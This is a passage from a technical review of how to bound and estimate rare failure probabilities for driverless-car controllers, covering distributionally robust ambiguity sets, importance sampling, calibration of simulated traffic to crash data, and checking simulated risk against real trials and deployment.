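With p = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.01 nats, the solution is r ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³, where the first term is about 0.0116 and the second about −0.0016. Every failing input becomes nearly 1,600 times as likely, and every other input becomes 0.16% less likely.

| Radius (nats) | Worst-case risk for a model risk of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.00001 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
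| 0.0001 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻² |

### Whether the bound can inform a decision

A radius of 0.01 nats is reasonable. If the input model is a standard normal distribution and the real standard deviation is 1.1, the divergence is 0.0097 nats. When failures are inputs above 5, that error raises the risk 9.6-fold, while the worst distribution within 0.01 nats of the model raises it about 4,700-fold. The bound is correct, but it allows for a distribution that differs from the model only in the total probability of failure, which few modelling mistakes would produce.

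The bound also depends only weakly on the controller's model risk. With a radius of 0.01 nats, a controller with a model risk of 10⁻⁹ has a worst case of 8 × 10⁻⁴, half the 1.6 × 10⁻³ for a controller with a model risk of 10⁻⁶. A worst case of 10⁻⁶ would require a model risk below e^(−10,000), so a regulator who set that limit would reject every controller. By the 3/N rule, about 1,900 real runs without a failure would give a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻³ with 95% confidence and no input model.

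The same ball is useful for common failures because it raises a failure probability of 5% only to 8.4%. Robust methods for controllers often deal with failure probabilities in that range. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) describes a filter that overrides unsafe actions. The paper sets the allowed failure probability at 5% when it varies the size of the ambiguity set.

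For rare failures, a tester can learn more by starting from the highest acceptable risk and calculating the break-even radius, at which the worst-case risk reaches that limit. If the model risk is 10⁻⁶ and the highest acceptable risk is 10⁻⁵, the break-even radius is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. In the normal example, an error of about 0.4% in the standard deviation is enough to reach it. Testers usually have no evidence that rules out an error this small.

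A KL ball around the input model P0 also excludes every distribution that gives any probability to inputs P0 can never produce, because the divergence is then infinite (*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). If P0 cuts the input off at 4 and the controller fails only above 5, the worst-case risk over the ball is zero for every radius.

### A ball of transport cost

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. In the version used here, moving a share m of the probability over a distance d adds m·d² to a total, and the ball of radius δ contains every distribution that can be reached from the input model with a total of at most δ². Because probability can move anywhere, the ball includes distributions that give probability to inputs the model never generates.

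To raise the failure probability, the cheapest plan moves passing inputs to the nearest failing input, starting with those that are already closest, until the budget runs out. The inputs it moves are exactly those within some distance u of the failure set. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst-case risk is therefore the model probability of an enlarged failure set:

worst-case risk = P0(distance from X to F ≤ u).

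The budget determines u, because the average squared distance to F, counting only inputs within u of F, must equal δ². The proof requires F to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

In the normal example with failures above 5 and δ = 0.01, the enlarged failure set starts at 3.74 instead of 5, and its probability is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 320 times the model risk. Shifting the whole distribution by 0.01 also uses the entire budget but raises the risk by only about 5%. If the model is cut off at 4, the worst case is still 7 × 10⁻⁵, whereas a KL ball would give zero.

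This extra reach requires the tester to define a distance between inputs. A traffic simulation mixes gaps in metres, speeds in metres per second and levels of road grip, so the tester has to decide how much a change in one counts relative to a change in another. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) treats the choice of metric as just as crucial as the choice of radius. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the dual result to whole paths and allows several limits at once, so a tester could limit changes in starting positions separately from changes in driver behaviour.

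### Distributionally Robust Importance Sampling

The enlarged failure set is often rare too, so plain Monte Carlo struggles to find either u or the final probability. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, propose an importance sampler for both, called Distributionally Robust Importance Sampling (DRIS). They assume independent standard normal inputs and a convex failure set, which means that any input on the straight line between two failures also fails. The method works as follows:

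1. Find the failing input closest to the origin, at distance D, and rotate the coordinates so that it lies on the first axis.
2. Draw N values of Y from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and draw all the other coordinates from the standard normal.
3. For a trial enlargement u, set the first coordinate to (D − u) + Y/(D − u). This places every draw beyond the nearest edge of the enlarged set, with the nearly exponential shape of the normal tail there.
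4. Compute the weighted average of the squared distance to F over the draws within u of it. Adjust u until this average equals δ².
5. Report the weighted share of draws that lie within that u.

Steps 4 and 5 use the same draws, so trying a new u takes no further sampling, only new distance calculations.

Ahn and colleagues prove that DRIS has vanishing relative error, a stronger guarantee than bounded relative error. For a fixed, large number of draws, the relative error tends to zero as the failure set moves away from the origin.

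The first experiment has two inputs and a wedge-shaped failure set, with δ = 0.001 and ten million draws per estimate. The table compares the variance of DRIS with that of plain Monte Carlo. The model risks come from integrating the normal density over the wedge.

| Distance D to the nearest failure | Model risk | Worst-case risk | Variance reduction | After allowing for computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
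| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 48 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 559 | 45 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,108 | 772 |
| 5 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 220,943 | 24,978 |

Most of this gain comes from shifting the proposal toward the enlarged set. Exponential tilting, an older method that also does this, reduced the variance 78,036-fold in the last row, so DRIS improves on it by a factor of about three. In the other experiment, on losses from options on five assets, the improvement over exponential tilting was a factor of about 1.5.

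The estimate is also far more precise than anyone's knowledge of δ can be. The 95% margin in the last row is 0.04% of the estimate, whereas doubling δ from 0.01 to 0.02 in the one-input example multiplies the worst-case risk by 2.7.

### When the failure set is unknown

DRIS cannot be applied directly to a black-box controller because it needs the distance from each draw to the failure set, and one simulated run shows only whether that input fails. Finding the nearest failure would take a separate search for every draw. DRIS also assumes that the failure set is convex, which is doubtful for a learned controller. The controller that fails both above 5 and below −4.5 violates this assumption. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method to non-convex sets would be challenging.

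The dual result does not require convexity, so a tester might approximate the distances to the failure set. Measuring distances only to known failures can make the computed worst case too low, because an undiscovered failure may be closer. An outer approximation of the failure set, such as the one that Deep-PrAE builds, may make the worst case too high but not too low, provided that Deep-PrAE's monotonicity assumption holds.

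A bound on how fast the safety score f can change would also work. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, an input with score f(x) is at least (f(x) − γ)/L away from failure. Using this lower bound in place of the true distance in the budget can only raise the worst-case risk. The enlarged set is then all inputs with f(x) ≤ γ + Lu. This is a failure set with a looser threshold, so the usual rare-event methods can estimate its probability. The approach might be practical for a rocket with a smooth control law, but for a neural network, L could be so large that the bound is useless.

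The requirement for normally distributed inputs is less of an obstacle, because many generative models turn normal noise into inputs, and a tester could put the ball around the noise distribution. But the worst case would then include only inputs that the generator can produce, which loses the main advantage of the Wasserstein ball.

### How the balls treat tails

The next table again uses the standard normal model. Each ball is just large enough to contain a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in density. The worst-case failure probability over a chi-squared ball is p + √(δp(1 − p)), where δ here is the ball's radius.

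| What the real distribution may be | Risk if failures lie above 5 | Risk if failures lie above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The input model itself | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation up to 1.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Anything in the chi-squared ball | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Anything in the KL ball | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Anything in the Wasserstein ball | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

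Moving the threshold from 5 to 10 makes failure more than 10¹⁶ times rarer under the model, but lowers the KL bound only sixfold and the Wasserstein bound elevenfold. Ahn and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein worst case cannot fall much faster than δ²/D², because the budget is always large enough to move a share δ²/D² of the probability from the centre of the distribution to distance D.

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, work out the corresponding laws for heavy-tailed models, in which the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−β):

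- **Wasserstein ball.** The worst-case tail falls like δx^(−s), where s is the power of distance in the transport cost. The model's own β has no effect on it.
- **KL ball.** The worst-case tail falls like η/(β ln x), which is slower than any power of x.
- **Chi-squared ball.** The worst-case tail falls like a power with half the model's exponent, so a safer model still gives a clearly lower bound.

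*What's in a ball?* (2015) criticizes KL balls because even the smallest one around a heavy-tailed model contains distributions with an infinite mean. It notes that Wasserstein balls lack some of the statistical justification for KL divergence, but can still be used around very crude models, such as a finite list of points.

Deo and Murthy (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* for design problems, such as how much generating capacity a power company should buy. As the permitted failure probability shrinks, KL and Wasserstein balls lead to exponentially higher costs than the true distribution requires. Suitably chosen divergences raise the cost by at most a constant or logarithmic factor, as does fixing the distribution of each input and allowing any dependence between them. This is less reassuring for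 a finished controller, whose safety margin is already fixed, because a constant factor in the margin can correspond to many orders of magnitude in the failure probability.

### Combining the two distances

Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, try to get the benefits of both balls when planning power systems. In their introductory example, electricity demand is extreme, at 4 units, with a probability of 1%. A Wasserstein budget of 0.15, with cost proportional to distance, pays for moving another 7.5% of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. The probability of the extreme event rises 8.5-fold. Their combined ball limits the sum

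(1 − β) × Wasserstein cost + β × KL divergence,

where β is now a weight between 0 and 1. With β = 0.97 and the same limit, the probability of the extreme event rises to 4.8% instead of 8.5%.

On a small test network, the combined ball led to a plan that cost about 8.5% less in normal conditions on held-out data than the plan from the plain Wasserstein ball. The expected shortfall in extreme conditions was practically the same, at 165 megawatt-hours a day compared with 166, so the plain ball's extra caution had no practical benefit in this test.

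The remedy is unlikely to work for failures as rare as one in a million. The KL term is meant to penalise large relative changes, but the penalty is proportional to the probability that changes, so raising a probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ adds only 0.00036 nats. Shen and colleagues prove that the combined ball, like the KL ball, only reweights scenarios already in the data.

### Choosing the radius

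The credibility of a worst-case bound depends on its radius, which testers can choose in several ways. One is to measure the distance between a fitted distribution and the data behind it, as Birghila and colleagues did with 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims. The resulting worst-case tails were only slightly more cautious than the ordinary 95% confidence interval, which they take as a sign that the fitted tail is good. But the claims contain no information about losses rarer than about one in 2,000 claims, so the agreement further out depends on the fitted formula.

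Shen and colleagues use the bootstrap to resample the scenarios, measure how far each resampled distribution lies from the original, and take the distance that 95% of them stay within. This accounts for random variation in the sample but not for scenarios missing from it. Huang, Lam and Liu found the same weakness in bootstrap intervals for heavy-tailed inputs.

Large-sample theory gives another way to set the radius of a KL ball. If a model has two fitted parameters and comes from the right family, its divergence from the truth is below about 3/N nats with 95% confidence, where N is the number of observations. A radius of 0.01 nats then corresponds to 300 observations, and the break-even radius of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to about 210,000. However, the 3/N rule holds only if the family is right, and in that case the tester should search only that family, which gives a far lower bound, as the second row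 of the table on tails shows.

Without an assumed family of distributions, data cannot justify a useful radius. The KL divergence between a continuous distribution and a finite set of observations is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is finite, but with d inputs it shrinks only about as fast as N^(−1/d). With 428 inputs, a million observations make it only about 3% smaller than one observation does. The underlying limit, according to Deo and Murthy, is that nobody can use N observations without further assumptions to identify a design whose failure probability is below 1/N.

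Evidence for a smaller set of input distributions has to come from outside the fit. Physical limits can exclude some inputs. A tester could also fit the model separately to different cities or years and use the distances between the fits, which would at least measure how much ordinary traffic varies. Neither kind of evidence helps much in estimating how often rare hazards occur, and the worst distribution in a ball differs from the model mostly in that frequency.

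### Reporting an interval or an average

Many testers trust the chosen family of input distributions and doubt only its parameters. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to the NASA Langley Uncertainty Quantification Challenge* (2020) keeps the parameter values that are consistent with the data and reports the lowest and highest failure probability among them. The bootstrap also gives an interval. A Bayesian tester can instead update a prior over the parameters with the data and average the failure probability over the posterior. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) treats the failure probability as random because the tester lacks knowledge of the system, and defines its mean this way.

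Suppose a tester has 100 observations of a normal input with known mean 0, and the standard deviation estimated from them is exactly 1. The controller fails when the input exceeds 5. With a standard uninformative prior, the results are as follows.

| Summary of the risk | Value |
|---|---|
| Using the fitted standard deviation | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Median over plausible standard deviations | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
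| Average over plausible standard deviations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 95% interval | 6 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The average is four times the median because the risk rises steeply with the standard deviation. Standard deviations above 1.10 have only a 10% probability but contribute about 60% of the average. The highest 1%, those above 1.19, contribute about a fifth. With 20 observations instead of 100, the average would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 80 times the median. As a rough rule, if the logarithm of the risk is normally distributed and one standard deviation of that logarithm corresponds to a factor of ten in risk, the average is 14 times the median.

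The average is the right number to use for some decisions. It is the tester's probability that the next run will fail, and multiplying it by the number of runs gives the expected number of failures. But it doesn't reflect that all the cars in a fleet share the same unknown parameters, so the outcome is likely to be much better or much worse than the average suggests. The average can also depend mostly on a guess. If the tester gives a 1% probability to a heavy-tailed model with a risk of 10⁻³, that model alone adds 10⁻⁵ to the average. An interval that ignores the least likely 5% of models could leave that model out.

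Reporting both the average failure probability and its spread avoids hiding either one. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) does this when the uncertainty is in a surrogate that may predict the system's response wrongly, rather than in the input model. It computes the failure probability for several settings of the surrogate's uncertain parameters, then calculates the average and a measure of spread.

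### Importance sampling for uncertain parameters

When a tester reweights the same runs for many parameter values, a proposal that suits one value may give a high variance for another. Baik, Byon and Ko (2023), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulations with Uncertain Parametric Input Model*, choose the proposal that minimizes the highest variance over the whole parameter set. An inner search finds the parameters that give a proposal its highest variance, and an outer search adjusts the proposal, a mixture of normal distributions, to reduce that variance.

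One test of the method used a formula with one normal input, whose mean could differ from zero by up to 0.3 and whose standard deviation could differ from 1 by up to 10%. The robust proposal put more draws at extreme inputs and lowered the worst-case variance by about 11% compared with the best proposal for the central model. It was slightly less efficient when the central model was right, but it was the better choice as long as the real range of parameters was at least 61% as wide as the assumed range.

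The failure probability in this test was 5%, so the result provides little evidence about rare failures, where a proposal could suit one parameter value far better than another. An ordinary proposal is sometimes already robust. In the example with failures above 5, the normal proposal centred on 5 needs 570 draws for a 10% relative error if the input's standard deviation is 1, and about 460 if it is 1.1.

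## Checking and correcting simulated risk with real data

Real driving can contradict a simulated failure probability much sooner than it can confirm one. Suppose a simulation gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per run, and the controller then completes 100,000 runs on real roads. If the estimate is right, the chance of two or more failures is 0.5%, so two failures would be strong evidence that the real risk is higher. Seeing no failures would be much weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the chance of that is 90% if the estimate is right and still 37% if the real risk is ten times as high.

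Testers therefore look for real data that accumulate faster than the controller's own failures, such as the crashes of human drivers.

### Calibrating simulated traffic to crash statistics

The Driving Intelligence Test, which Liu and colleagues propose for independent assessment of driverless cars, uses human crash records to adjust its simulated traffic. Drivers modelled on ordinary traffic data do not crash at realistic rates, because those data contain too few crashes to learn from. The researchers therefore inject human errors. At each time step, a simulated driver may overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, with a set probability. These lapses lead to blind cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts. Calibration then adjusts how often each kind of error occurs:

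1. Use studies of crash causes to set A_ki, the contribution of error i to the frequency of crash type k.
2. Choose a factor I_i between 0.5 and 2 for each error, so that the predicted frequencies Σ_i A_ki I_i come as close as possible to the recorded ones. "Close" means the smallest sum of absolute differences over all crash types.
3. Multiply each error's probability by its factor, simulate again, and repeat.

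Step 2 assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors. This is right when a single lapse is enough to cause a crash. If twice as many drivers miss a red light, for example, there will be about twice as many crashes. But some crashes take two independent lapses, such as one driver cutting in blindly while the driver behind is looking away. Doubling the probability of a lapse then quadruples these crashes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality holds only locally, so they limit and repeat the adjustments.

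Repeating the adjustment may not always make the simulation match the records. Suppose every crash of one type requires two lapses, and the simulation produces twice as many of these crashes as the records show. The rule halves the probability of a lapse, which cuts the crashes to a quarter of their simulated number, or half the recorded number. The next round doubles the probability and restores the original error. Most crash types probably mix single and double lapses, in which case the adjustments should settle. Once they do, the tester can compare the last simulation with the records directly, so the match no longer depends on crashes being proportional to the probability of a lapse.

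A harder problem is that different error rates can produce the same crash statistics. If drivers make a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles and the people around them fail to avoid a crash 3% of the time, there are three crashes per million miles. An error every 1,000 miles with a 0.3% failure rate gives the same result. But a driverless car that fails to avoid 1% of other drivers' errors would crash once per million miles in the first kind of traffic and once per 100,000 miles in the second. The tester cannot determine from crash records alone which kind matches real traffic, so calibration also requires data on errors that did not end in a crash.

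### Results on an open-source driving system

In Part II of their study, Liu and colleagues report that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. The calibration aims to match crash statistics, so this agreement mainly shows that the fit worked. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

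They then tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban route, using the adversarial driving environment. The estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. A tenfold calibration error like the one above would still leave this rate far above the human rate, but it could easily change whether a system with a crash rate close to the human rate appears safer than human drivers.

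The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when an encroaching vehicle was in a specific position relative to it. The developers fixed the fault. In most of the tests and in the crash estimate, the software received the exact positions of other road users instead of using its cameras and other sensors.

Finally, the researchers ran the software in a real car on a test track, surrounded by virtual traffic. They saw various crashes, which they describe as consistent with the simulation, but they do not give a crash rate. Such a test can reveal errors in how the simulator models the car's motion, but not in how it models other drivers, because the virtual traffic on the track comes from the same model.

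### Matching the mix of crashes

Another way to check simulated crashes is to compare their types with those of real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for CrashSim, a program that turns recorded traffic scenes into crashes. A vision-language model picks a plausible conflict in the scene, the program retrieves a similar real crash from a small library, and a diffusion model generates the vehicles' movements to match.

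The total variation distance between generated and real crashes was 0.093 over five broad categories, such as lane-change and intersection conflicts, so 9.3% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match the real mix. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, was 0.078 over sixteen finer types. Without the vision-language model, the two figures rose to 0.281 and 0.185.

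The agreement is partly built in, because Peng and colleagues gave the vision-language model real crash-type statistics in its instructions. The remaining mismatch is that lane-change crashes are too common, because the recorded scenes contain many cars in adjacent lanes. They also compared the process leading to impact, and found that emergency reactions such as braking made up 22% of it in generated crashes and 32% in real ones.

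None of these figures measures how often crashes happen. A simulator could reproduce the mix of crash types perfectly and still produce a hundred times too many crashes. Omitting a type that accounts for 1% of human crashes would add only 0.01 to the total variation distance, even if the controller under test fails mostly in that way.

### Combining many simulations with few real trials

If a tester can run the same scenario in reality and in simulation, the pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the tester can correct for it. The standard tool is the control variate, an auxiliary quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and easier to average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use simulated results this way. Let Yᵢ be the real outcome of scenario i and Gᵢ its simulated outcome, for n paired scenarios, and let G′ⱼ be the simulated outcomes of k further scenarios.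 The estimate of the real average is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ.

The second sum uses the plentiful simulations, and the first corrects them with the real trials. If all the scenarios come from the operating distribution P, the terms in β cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is. With the best β, its variance is

(Var(Y)/n) · [1 − ρ²k/(n + k)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. As k grows, the bracket falls to 1 − ρ² and no further. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the same formula with β = 1 for means, and a later version called PPI++ estimates β from the data. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the corresponding rule of thumb that the number of real observations needed falls by about ρ².

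In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up and places objects. The table combines their results with those of *Sim2Val*. The car's figures are for its average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, and the walking robot's are for its average error in following speed commands.

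| System | Paired real trials | Correlation | Benefit from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Variance 83% lower, equivalent to 807 real trials |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| Robot arm trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm trained on several objects, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
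| The same arm, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

For the four-legged robot, the researchers used some of the pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated one. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6% because the training pairs could no longer be used in the estimate. *Sim2Val* equates this result with having 38% more real tests, but that figure doesn't account for the pairs used in training. Based on the variances, the gain is equivalent to about 6% more tests.

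*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with normally distributed data and unlimited simulations, PPI++ improves on the n real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). For 200 trials the limit is 0.071, which the robot's correlation of 0.073 barely exceeded. Estimating β from the same trials that provide the correction can also make the confidence interval too narrow. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar warning about training the predictor on those trials.

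Exact pairs are often impossible to arrange. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a predictor on other data, such as results from older versions of a controller, and corrects it with real trials held out from its training. This reduced the variance by 38.4% in one driving experiment, though that experiment used a detailed simulator in place of real roads. The method also reduced the variance for a real robot arm stacking blocks, with 100 real attempts and 5,000 simulated ones.

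### What paired trials do not correct

The extra scenarios have to come from real operation, for example from recorded drives. If the tester generates them from the input model P0 instead, the terms in β no longer cancel. For a failure probability, the bias is

β · [P0(F_sim) − P(F_sim)],

where F_sim is the set of inputs that fail in simulation. The paired trials correct simulator error, but this bias is model error, and it stays the same however many pairs the tester adds. Badithela and colleagues had to compromise here. They paired about 120 real objects with digital copies but drew the additional simulated objects from an online collection, so their guarantee depends on treating the two collections as samples from one distribution.

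Even with perfect sampling, these methods help only modestly when failures are rare. Suppose one run in a million fails, the simulator predicts 80% of the real failures, and 20% of its predicted failures are false alarms. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is about 0.8. With unlimited simulation, estimating the failure probability to 10% relative error takes 36 million real runs, compared with 100 million using real runs alone.

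If the real trials contain no failures at all, the simulations cannot lower the assumption-free bound. Every real failure either also fails in simulation or does not, so

P(F) ≤ P(F_sim) + P(real run fails, simulated run passes).

A tester with enough recorded scenarios can estimate the first term as precisely as needed, but only paired trials give information about the second term. If n pairs contain no such case, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 3/n on the second term with 95% confidence. After 10,000 such pairs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, and adding simulations without matching real runs does not lower it.

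When all the paired runs pass in both reality and simulation, every correction is zero, and so is the calculated variance of the corrections. The usual large-sample interval then reflects only the simulations and leaves out the uncertainty from having few real trials. The result may be one failure in a million, give or take a few per cent. Badithela and colleagues use an interval that is valid for any number of trials. Its width stopped shrinking at a level set by their 60 real trials, even when they used as many as 50,000 additional simulations.

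Choosing real trials non-uniformly helps if the predictor can identify where failures are likely. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) selects items from a fixed pool one at a time, favouring those with uncertain predictions, and weights each correction by the inverse of the item's selection probability. A tester could use this method to decide which recorded scenarios to stage on a track. The proof requires each remaining scenario's selection probability to be at least τ times its value under uniform selection. Scenarios that the predictor wrongly rates as safe may get only this minimum probability, so n trials without a failure could bound the rate of such failures only at about 3/(τn).

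### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and a fleet can record them without anyone being hurt. One measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Call anything under one second a near miss, and treat zero as a crash. Then

P(crash) = P(near miss) · P(crash | near miss).

The tester can count near misses to estimate the first factor. For the second, extreme value theory suggests fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which near misses fall short of one second. A crash is a shortfall of a full second, so

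P(crash | near miss) = (1 + ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale in seconds and ξ is the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−1/σ).

The estimated share of near misses that end in a crash is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. With a scale of 0.145 seconds and ξ = 0, one near miss in a thousand ends in a crash. At the same scale, ξ = −0.1 gives 8 in a million, and ξ = 0.1 gives about 5 in a thousand. When the true shape is 0 but the tester has to estimate both parameters, standard large-sample formulas imply that a 10% relative error takes about 33,000 near misses. Counting crashes would take 100,000, so extrapolation reduces the number needed by only a factor of three. If one near miss in a million ended in a crash, extrapolation would take roughly 700,000 near misses instead of 100 million, but the result would depend more on the fitted curve being right far beyond the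 data.

The extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a controller that detects a hazard but brakes slightly late, since braking a little later would turn a near miss into a crash. The assumption fails for a controller that normally stops for pedestrians with two seconds to spare but fails to detect the pedestrian once in a million encounters. Its near misses may show nothing unusual before it hits someone at full speed.

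Autoware had no collisions in 150 tests with pedestrians at a crosswalk, and in 93% of them it waited cautiously before driving on. But it had collisions in 79% of tests where pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk. A curve fitted to the margins at crosswalks would not have predicted that collision rate, even though both kinds of test involve pedestrians crossing the road.

A tester can improve a simulated estimate by taking the frequency of near misses from fleet records and using rare-event simulation only to estimate the chance that a near miss becomes a crash. This removes errors in how often the input model produces near misses, but leaves any error in simulating what follows one. Comparing how often real and simulated margins fall below several thresholds, say two seconds, one second and half a second, would show whether the two frequencies diverge as the margin shrinks.

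### Comparing predictions with deployment

The most convincing test of a simulated failure rate is to publish it before release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards. The comparison requires the same software, similar roads, one definition of failure and no human intervening. The OpenPilot comparison was inconclusive because humans supervised the cars.

Driverless fleets avoid that ambiguity. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes large simulated deployments that measure aggregate performance, and a developer could later check such predictions against real driving. If simulation predicts one crash per million miles, ten million real miles should produce between 4 and 17 crashes. A real rate three times higher would produce about 30, so the error would almost certainly show. A predicted death rate would take longer to check because deaths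 are rarer.

Simulated and real crash totals could match even if the simulation overestimates some crash types and underestimates others, so the comparison should cover each type separately, which takes more real-world miles.

### What a validation set can miss

Deployment can also reveal hazards that do not show up in an average crash rate. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column about world models and roadworks, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water. In late June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones on high-speed roads and keep driving fast. The column assumes that Waymo's training systems included such scenes. The recalls do not show what Waymo had simulated, but they suggest several ways any test set can miss a familiar hazard.

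The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. A car that drives through an empty construction zone at full speed hits nothing, so a safety score based on time-to-collision would count the run as a pass. The tester therefore has to define entering the zone as a failure.

Another is a missing combination of a closure and a second hazard. DoNews distinguishes a car that does not recognise the closure from one that recognises it but gives priority to avoiding something else. A set of construction zones with no other hazards could expose the failure to recognise a closure, but would never trigger the wrong choice of priority because the car would have nothing else to avoid.

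The 3/N rule assumes independent runs, but encounters with flooding may not be independent. Suppose a fleet drives through standing water 100 times without a failure. If the encounters were independent, the failure probability per encounter would be below 3% with 95% confidence. But if they all happened in three storms, on a few streets with water of similar depth, they provide about as much evidence as a number of independent trials closer to three than to a hundred.

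After repairing the fault, the developer would have to repeat the whole risk estimate, not just replay the recalled scenes. The column reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and in Michigan found a "seesaw effect", in which further training makes a driving model safer in some situations and less safe in others.

A tester can roughly estimate the total probability of the hazards not yet seen from the number seen exactly once. If hazard i occurs in a run with probability pᵢ, the expected number of hazards seen exactly once in N runs is Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives almost exactly the expected total probability of the unseen hazards, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N. This is the Good–Turing estimate. If a million recorded runs contain 40 kinds of hazard that occurred once each, new kinds should appear about 40 times in the next million runs. The estimate does not indicate how many of them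 the controller would handle safely, and it depends on how finely the tester sorts the hazards. If the tester files every flooded road under "wet weather", deep water will count as a hazard the fleet has already seen.
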